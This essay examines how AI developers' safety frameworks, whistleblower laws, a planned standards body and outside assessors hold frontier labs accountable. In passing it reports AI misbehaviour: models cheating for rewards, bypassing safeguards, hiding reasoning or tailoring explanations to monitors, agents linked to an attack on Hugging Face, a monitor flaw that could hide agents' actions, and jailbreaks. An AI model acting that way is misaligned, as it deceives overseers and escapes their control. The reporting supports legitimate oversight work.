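California and the European Union now give some AI whistleblowers legal protection. California's protections are in SB 53, its frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have also covered people who report breaches of its AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers in general, including contractors, former staff and job applicants |
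| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's duties for AI developers | Breaches of the AI Act and of certain other EU laws |
| Who can receive the report | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | The employer's reporting channel or a public authority, and in limited cases the public |
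| The employer's channel | Large developers must accept anonymous reports and update the person monthly | Employers with 50 or more workers must have a channel and generally respond within three months |

SB 53 can protect a tester who reports that a company broke its own framework. The law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that managers skipped a required test can report a possible breach of state law. If the company punishes the employee and the dispute goes to court, the employee must first show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

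SB 53's special protection does not cover a product engineer who happens to notice a problem, or an outside red-teamer. Other California laws may help an engineer who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations, but many safety concerns involve neither. SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who had objected to OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update would probably have struggled to meet that test.

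The EU protects more kinds of workers, and it protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But they must be reporting a breach of EU law, and a company can drop a voluntary promise without breaking the AI Act. An employee in San Francisco who contacts EU regulators may also struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

Legal protection also works slowly. A court can award compensation to someone who lost a job, but the case may take years, while someone on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor. Retaliation is even harder to prove when a former manager quietly discourages another company from hiring someone. Participants in Widder and colleagues' study worried about both money and bad references, and neither California nor EU law removes those worries.

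### Staff acting together

An employer can replace one objector more easily than hundreds. One engineer interviewed by Widder and colleagues thought that ultimatums worked better when managers feared losing a large group of employees. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman in 2023. This showed how much power they had together, although they used it to bring back a chief executive.

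In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the news site Infobae, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said the signatories wanted the ability to pause if necessary.

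Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed. An Anthropic employee who agrees with the chief executive in public takes far less risk than the anonymous signatories of 2024 did. The letter is good evidence that many employees want governments to act, but little evidence of whether they could safely oppose a release their own leaders wanted.

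Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported in February that some AI experts were quitting in protest or publicly raising grave concerns. Resigning can draw attention to a problem, but the company also loses someone who might have detected the next one. Some engineers in Widder and colleagues' study found that their employer hired a replacement and carried on.

Axios's 24 November report on fears about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI described a more direct disagreement over releases. According to Daily Sabah's summary, the sources were concerned that reinforcement learning can teach capable models to cheat for rewards and bypass safeguards, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees disagreed about whether researchers could solve these problems.

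Business Today describes a compromise under discussion in which the companies would offer advanced models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Researchers warned that even internal testing and use carried risks. Several employees told Axios that executives had lost touch with how serious the dangers were, according to Infobae.

Axios had enough sources to show that there was serious debate inside the companies, but not to measure how many of their thousands of employees shared these doubts. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. The sources' anonymity makes their claims harder to check, but it is understandable because SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press.

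Both companies replied by pointing to their recent safety measures. Anthropic added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company's responsibility begins in training. These replies concern what the companies might do with their models. IBTimes UK noted that the report included no response from executives to the accusation that they would put profits first.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly. A congressional hearing would let lawmakers question them about specific models and decisions, but anyone who testified in public would lose the anonymity that had let them speak to Axios.

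## What does the company gain from having the rules?

A published safety framework gives worried employees, journalists and regulators something to cite against the company. But developers wrote such frameworks before any law required them, so their leaders presumably expected to benefit. Some benefits are practical, such as smoother work between teams, while others depend on how customers, investors and lawmakers see the company.

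### Coordination and a common public position

Research, security, product and legal teams can disagree about when a model is ready. With written rules, they don't have to argue again for each model about which test results count and who has to sign off. Before its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had not clearly settled which team should respond to warnings. Its September 2026 guidelines for safety cases in training list the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers, according to thezvi. They also provide for "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff to the approvers, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the power.

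Anthropic also uses its policy to give teams common targets. Version 3.0 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for the coming months and years in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to start unusually ambitious research projects on security. Anthropic says that missing these goals would "reflect poorly" on the company, but Williams and Freund note that it does not treat them as hard commitments. Managers can therefore plan around a goal and later drop it without breaking the policy.

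A framework also gives everyone who speaks for the company the same text to work from. For example, OpenAI's staff can refer officials in both California and the European Union to the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May (OpenAI, 2026).

A common position also helps when a company is under attack. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. According to thezvi, OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". A company that has already published its rules can make that offer more credibly, because it can propose them as a starting point. But a public position can also help a company's opponents. Uthmeier's filing cited OpenAI's own warnings about the dangers of AI.

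### Why organisations keep rules they do not always follow

Conventional theories hold that organisations have departments, posts and procedures because complicated work needs coordination and control. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that this need cannot fully explain why formal structures spread, because the structures don't reliably control the work. Earlier research had found that organisations often break their own rules, fail to carry out decisions and inspect work too vaguely to control it.

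The two sociologists proposed that people come to see certain structures as the mark of a responsible organisation, and called these beliefs "myths" because people assume the structures are valuable without checking the results. An organisation that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy. Outsiders become more willing to fund it and less likely to call it negligent, and critics on its own staff have less to complain about. A No Smoking rule, for example, helps an employer avoid a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Economic forecasts can reassure investors who never read them, and if the plan fails, managers can point to the forecasts as proof that they were careful.

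General rules often fit badly with particular tasks, so strict compliance would slow the work down, and close inspection would reveal how often people depart from the rules. Organisations therefore tend to separate the formal structure from daily work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They leave the work to professionals, avoid inspection, keep their goals vague and count activities instead of results. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals, which "treat, not cure, patients".

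Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. Employees who believe in the official structure may work hard behind the scenes to make it succeed. The paper leaves open whether decoupled organisations do more good than harm overall.

Decoupling is most likely where outsiders struggle to judge the results. A customer can inspect a car, but it is harder to tell how well a school has taught its pupils. Some qualities of an AI model are easy to judge and others are hard. A programmer can quickly see whether a model writes working code, but not whether it would help one user in a million make a weapon. The theory therefore predicts that a developer will control the usefulness of its models more tightly than their safety.

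### Testing the theory on AI developers

If Meyer and Rowan are right, AI companies should have similar frameworks but behave quite differently. All twelve published frameworks provide for deployment safeguards, but METR found that only eight include conditions for halting development, which could be far more expensive to apply. This fits the theory, although companies may also have copied Anthropic because its approach made sense.

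The theory also predicts vague goals. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk but gives no number. However, nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe precisely, so OpenAI would have trouble choosing a number even with the best intentions. The vague wording is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI wants to avoid being judged.

Evidence of decoupling between rules and practice is mixed. Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval, and OpenAI left dangerous evaluations unmonitored while promising careful preparation in its published framework. In other cases, safety rules have clearly changed the work, as with Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's expanded monitoring. Both are costly to run, and a company that wanted only to appear safe could have spent less.

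Meyer and Rowan's prediction that organisations will minimise inspection fits the evidence less well. OpenAI has signed access agreements with four third-party assessors, and Anthropic has promised third-party evaluators permanent access of the kind its employees have. A defender of the theory could answer that inspection can itself become a ceremony. Companies would show that their inspections are more than ceremony by letting inspectors choose what to examine and publish findings the companies dislike.

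Organisations can also respond to a gap between their rules and their practice by promising reform, though this makes the current rules look inadequate. OpenAI made such a promise when it announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework and described safety cases as something to build towards.

### Do safety rules reassure customers and investors?

Meyer and Rowan's largest claim is that approved structures bring in resources. They suggested testing it by asking how much banks would lend to companies that differed only in such structures. Researchers could run a similar experiment by offering corporate buyers the same AI model from two developers, one with a safety framework and one without.

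The available evidence is less direct, but companies clearly value being associated with safety. On 4 December 2026, executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended a reception at Buckingham Palace, where King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles for AI. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles call for AI developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but their backers did not design them to shape regulation. Meyer and Rowan listed endorsements by important people among the ways organisations gain standing without showing results. The companies got royal approval for a principle that imposes no specific duty on them, though this does not show that any customer bought more as a result.

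Safety rules can also damage trust. Williams and Freund report that when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, some people lost confidence in its other commitments. Critics complained that the company had let the promise appear more binding than it was. A developer that had never made such a promise would have avoided this complaint. Investors may not welcome strict rules, since delaying a release also delays revenue.

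### From company frameworks to law

Meyer and Rowan noted that powerful organisations try to have their own procedures adopted as rules for everyone. Car makers, for instance, try to influence the legal standards for a satisfactory car, so that rivals must compete under rules that suit existing manufacturers.

AI developers have had considerable success at shaping the law through their own rules. According to Williams and Freund, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, which has a code of practice that spells out its requirements in more detail. An established developer gains from such laws even if they are demanding, because it has already hired the staff, built the tests and written the documents. A law based on a different idea, such as a government licence for each model, could have required it to start again.

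One interpretation is that companies tried something new and lawmakers adopted what worked. In 2023, officials had little experience testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. By the time they wrote the laws, they could compare several companies' frameworks and see which measures had been carried out. A company that had already published a safety framework would also struggle to convince a legislature that it couldn't publish one.

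The less favourable interpretation is that companies wrote the standard by which the law now judges them. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar problem in her 1992 article *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*. US civil rights law prohibited employment discrimination but did not clearly define it. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, her thesis was that employers had to work out what the term meant and measure their own compliance. They set up internal legal structures that served as symbols of attention to the law, according to a grant summary on Grantome for Edelman's later research. An employer could point to its anti-discrimination office as a sign of compliance, whether or not the office reduced discrimination.

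If Edelman's argument applies to AI, developers will produce special compliance documents, interpret unclear duties in ways they can meet, and persuade regulators to accept the documents as proof of safety. OpenAI has already produced a Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. There is some evidence that developers also interpret duties in ways they can meet, since they choose the thresholds in the frameworks that California's SB 53 requires them to follow. It is too early to judge whether regulators will accept the documents as proof of safety, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026.

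AI developers also had an advantage over the employers in Edelman's study, who were interpreting a law that already existed. The developers had procedures before lawmakers acted, so they could influence both the law's text and its later interpretation.

However, the law has also influenced the companies. OpenAI began covering manipulation again in the document it wrote to meet legal requirements. Williams and Freund find that Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly match what developers are expected to report under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic introduced these reports the month after SB 53 took effect, so it may have designed them partly with the law in mind.

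Lawmakers also added duties that go beyond the companies' promises, such as legal protection for some whistleblowers, but left the companies more control over how much risk is acceptable. Weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic could drop its promise to pause, because the law holds a developer to its current framework without fixing all of its contents. Both interpretations are therefore partly right, since lawmakers learned from the companies how to organise safety work but let them keep many of the most important judgements.

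### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Written rules can also help a company refuse an important customer. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, but the two later disagreed over how the department could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

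The dispute concerned Anthropic's usage policy for customers, not its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic would have objected to these uses even if Claude had been well below every capability threshold.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to give way. On 3 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, excluded the company from the department's supply chain under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions in court. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

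Anthropic's restrictions became evidence against it in the Washington case. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary of the ruling, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Department of War argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority considered the concern reasonable.

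According to the ruling quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but the majority held that the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, which would have ruled out punishing a supplier for restrictions it adopted in good faith.

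The policy helped Anthropic explain its refusal. A company with published terms can tell a customer that it applies the same limits to others, so the refusal is less likely to look like hostility towards that customer. But the policy could not stop the government from excluding Anthropic. Defence contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department, although the ruling does not prevent other federal agencies from buying it.

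Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

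Anthropic lost a lot by keeping its restrictions, so its decision is stronger evidence of commitment than a postponed release. It is weaker evidence that the written policy controlled the company, because Amodei agreed with the restrictions and Anthropic could have granted the Pentagon an exception. A better test of the policy would be a case in which the chief executive wanted the contract but the rules prevented the company from accepting its terms.

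### A standards body for the industry

If a company's rules can drive customers away, the company has a reason to want its competitors to adopt similar rules. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI with US government backing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

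Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have provisionally named their AI safety group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. They had first wanted a body under federal supervision, but the White House's draft order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report.

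The new body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. It would also specify how developers should keep the voluntary promises they have already made. This could be its most useful task, since each company now interprets its own promises. The founders had not decided whether the body should test models itself. Doing so might duplicate the work of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

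Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled their planned standards body on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the AI body would lack that supervision, and its founders have not said how it would enforce its standards. Without supervision or a means of enforcement, a company might ignore a decision it disliked.

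Finding independent leaders could also be difficult. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who heads METR, and Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both know the subject well, but METR assesses models from the founding companies, and Christiano would be helping to set standards for a company that his board oversees. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list, so it might turn out that neither is involved.

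### Do shared rules protect the largest firms?

Critics suspect that the leading developers want common rules to hold back competitors. Business Today raised this suspicion in a headline, "AI safety or market control?" Part of the argument is that the cost of compliance weighs more heavily on smaller developers. If meeting a standard cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but 40% for one that earns $50 million.

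The content of the rules may matter even more. A standard that required developers to monitor users and cut off access would effectively ban open models above the threshold. A developer can do both when it runs a model on its own computers, but can do neither once it publishes the weights for anyone to download. 李 reports that some people fear the new body will create barriers for open-source developers and give them little say in the standards.

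OpenAI replies that common international standards would solve collective action problems, in which each company would accept a restriction if the others did but none wants to go first. Anthropic makes the same argument about slowing down alone, and Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real. A company could therefore ask for the same rule whether it wanted to be more careful or to burden its rivals.

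The planned body's first steps give the critics only limited support. Its founders do not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments, so the founders would bear most of the burden at first. But the body would set the criteria for which models need assessment, and could later widen them to cover a competitor that was catching up.

Support for shared standards does not divide neatly by company size, either. Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, one of the largest companies, rejects them and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). In November, Mistral and Cohere, which are much smaller than OpenAI, joined it and Anthropic in signing a declaration that commits them to common technical standards and some independent testing. Google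 and Meta did not sign, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the declaration, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

A law would address part of the market-control charge better than a private agreement would. Legislators can exempt small developers and hear from companies that the founders of a standards body did not invite. thezvi points out that companies acting together in response to a law or lawsuit also avoid the antitrust problem that competitors face when they agree among themselves to slow down. Large companies would still lobby over the details, but critics could see the bill and contest it before it passed.

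### When the rules restrain the company

A rule restrains employees and strengthens the company when the company's leaders decide what the rule means and want the behaviour it requires. Google's review of sensitive research limited what its researchers could publish and gave the company more control over its reputation. A rule that requires an engineer to stop a runaway test also helps protect the company from lawsuits and the loss of customers. In both cases, employees have to obey the rule, but senior managers can change it or grant an exception.

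A rule restrains the company only if it prevents something its leaders want to do and they can't quickly rewrite it or interpret it away. Anthropic's old promise to pause might have met the first condition, but the company removed it before it ever had to pause. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to block some Risk Reports comes closer to meeting both, although executives can influence when that power applies.

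Some rules both restrain and strengthen a company. Williams and Freund argue that an actual pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that the company took the risks seriously, because it would have been so expensive. Similarly, Anthropic lost business in the Pentagon dispute, but other customers now have better reason to believe that it will enforce its terms. A promise is less convincing if executives can withdraw it as soon as it becomes expensive, so a company that keeps full control of its rules gives up some of the trust it could gain from them.

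The planned standards body could increase that trust in its founders, but only if they gave up some control. It would need the power to publish a finding that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had broken a promise, and the company would have to lose something it valued as a result.

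## What can outsiders see and check?

To find that a company has broken a promise, outsiders have to know what the company did, and the company holds most of the evidence. They have several ways of getting at it, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

| Form of scrutiny | A claim it can verify | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Reading what the company publishes | The company promised a test and reported a result | Whether staff ran the test as described |
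| Testing a model through limited access | A particular attack gets past the safeguards | What the model could do without them |
| Testing with safeguards removed | The model can carry out a dangerous task | How the model behaves in the company's own work |
| Examining internal records | A monitor covered a certain training run | Whether the company handed over every relevant record |
| Working inside the company | Staff follow the written procedure | Whatever the company keeps off limits |

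Anyone can read a system card, but only a few people can work inside a company, and everyone else has to trust their account. It therefore matters who chose those few people and who can edit what they write.

### What companies publish

A developer decides what goes into its system cards. In a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a reporting scheme for AI developers, OpenAI said that it includes outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant".

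Some testers publish their own summaries. In *Scheming research*, Apollo Research reports that it compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming. To judge Sol's safety from this comparison, a reader would also need to know whether the older models were safe enough.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 opens with a dated list of corrections made after publication. Most are trivial, such as a test score that fell from 70.7% to 70.6%. One correction narrowed a promise about "all future models" to "all future frontier models". Anthropic said this matched the wording of its original commitment. Few readers would have noticed the change without the list.

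A Risk Report contains more of the company's reasoning, but the evidence behind it may stay private even if nothing is redacted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 report. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, but its report relied heavily on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how staff used the models, all of which it only summarised. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but it did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

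METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Updates* dates the review of the misalignment section to 20 October and the review of the automated research section to 5 November. Readers waited at least seven weeks for the first outside opinion, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during that time.

Some developers publish less. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model V3.2 in December 2025 with a system card that mentioned no pre-release safety tests, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results, but outsiders had no way to know.

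DeepSeek published V3.2's weights, so outsiders could test the model themselves, but only once anyone could download it. Transformer thought the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. If it had been, DeepSeek could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. People discovered only after the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies still circulate.

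### Scoring the frameworks

Outsiders can also compare companies' published rules. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They based the criteria on risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and sorted them into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They gave reasons and quoted the framework for each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute a specific judgement.

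Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve considerably by copying their competitors. The gap between this combined score and the median was largest in governance, at 75% to 20%.

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, because they relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a way to measure them. They mostly described research they hoped to do on loss of control, rather than safeguards against it. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic received 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer.

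The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a young industry, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. They checked whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A company can earn points for promising to monitor its models and still leave some tests unmonitored, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face. A company that works carefully but writes little down would score badly.

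Scores also go out of date. Anthropic replaced its top-ranked policy two months after the study. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened their commitments without clear justification. They recommend change logs because outsiders otherwise struggle to tell sensible revisions from unjustified weakening.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, grades companies on their practices as well as their frameworks. Reviewers for its AI Safety Index assess six domains, which an earlier edition divided into 33 indicators. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five domains. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a wider range of outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

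Anthropic came first in both rankings, though its framework earned only about a third of the available points. A high rank shows only that a company does better than its competitors, which may all be doing badly.

### Government testers

In November 2024 the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the cybersecurity tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level. The testers also used jailbreaks to get answers that the safeguards should have blocked.

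The US institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one is called the AI Security Institute. Both test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. By September 2025, the US centre had spent more than a year evaluating the models' abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. OpenAI had also worked with both institutes to red-team its safeguards against biological misuse.

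A voluntary agreement depends on the company continuing to share its models. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the UK institute access beforehand, although it had done so for similar American bodies. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to the model.

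Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when ITPro published its article. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". But the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month. The policy may therefore mean that American authorities test first, and that the institute can't test a model before release only if the company releases it before the institute has had a chance.

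METR, an American non-profit, evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release and published a summary on launch day. The UK institute has tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so its exclusion in September did not end its work with the company.

### Beyond the customer's version

Testers who have only the customer's version of a model may measure its refusals instead of its abilities. For a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final model and a version without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). METR could also read all of the model's written reasoning, which customers do not normally see in full. Reading it helps testers detect whether the model is deliberately underperforming.

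Testing a model can't show how a company supervises the thousands of copies its staff use, so outsiders need internal records to check this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents could escape control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test internal models and see unpublished evidence about how they control their agents. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report covering all four.

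The assessment covered only 16 February to 16 March, so it could not have found the unauthorised internet access at OpenAI in late May. Records can show whether a company followed its rules during a given month, but someone has to keep reviewing them to catch later violations.

Two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, got a closer look at OpenAI's daily work that summer. They spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its internal agents, with access to its code and documentation and help from some technical staff. The exercise began on 21 July, the day after OpenAI linked its own agents to the Hugging Face attack. The researchers found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

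### OpenAI's November agreements

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The company presented its agreements of 16 November with four assessors as the first phase of such work. The terms quoted by thezvi differ considerably between the four:

| Assessor | What it examines | Access and time |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
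| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks with selected models, test results and safety-case documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers work at OpenAI, mainly to help its own staff |

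METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitors but still have to agree on its scope. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would include information that outsiders rarely see about how evaluation results affect decisions to release a model.

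Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically infeasible to share, that would create a security risk or that it needs to protect as intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It may not withhold information just because it is unfavourable. The intellectual property exception could still be large, since the details of how a company trains a model are both its main trade secret and the best evidence of what the model learned to do.

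OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio.

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that staff switched off a monitor for a weekend. If Apollo can't find the gap in the records and OpenAI declines to formally attest to it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but also lets the company keep an accurate, embarrassing account out of the report.

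### Is this what an employee could see?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. This access matters because an employee might mention a problem that none of the agreed documents covers and that an assessor may not know to ask about.

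OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The company presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement six technology companies signed in September. thezvi thinks this claim is plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

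Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the terms. They had worked closely with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said it fired them over how they had shared information with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. The three may resent their former employer, but they know what its employees can see. After the firings, other staff may be more cautious about what they tell an assessor, even in an approved conversation.

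In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, also complained, writing that OpenAI was treating one part of a model's training as the whole scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, accused Meinke of misrepresenting the initial access OpenAI had planned. According to Chen, the assessors had access to the company's largest training run, transcripts, monitors and staff, and could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side had publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused.

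The two accounts may be partly compatible, since Apollo's assessment has two stages and the first focuses on training. But one of the four claims Apollo agreed to assess is that models have not tried to undermine their developers during internal use. Data from training cannot verify that claim, however much of it OpenAI provides. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Nightingale's researchers warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

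As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor could therefore complete the agreed work without finding out whether the Safety Advisory Group saw a report before a release, or whether staff paused work after a severe alert.

### What Anthropic has done

Dario Amodei made Anthropic's promise on 12 September, and OpenAI followed. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They still had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

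Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague, while OpenAI gives Apollo a list of approved contacts. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR must keep the work separate in return, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see it.

Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. Anthropic has therefore come much closer than OpenAI to what both chief executives promised, but only with METR.

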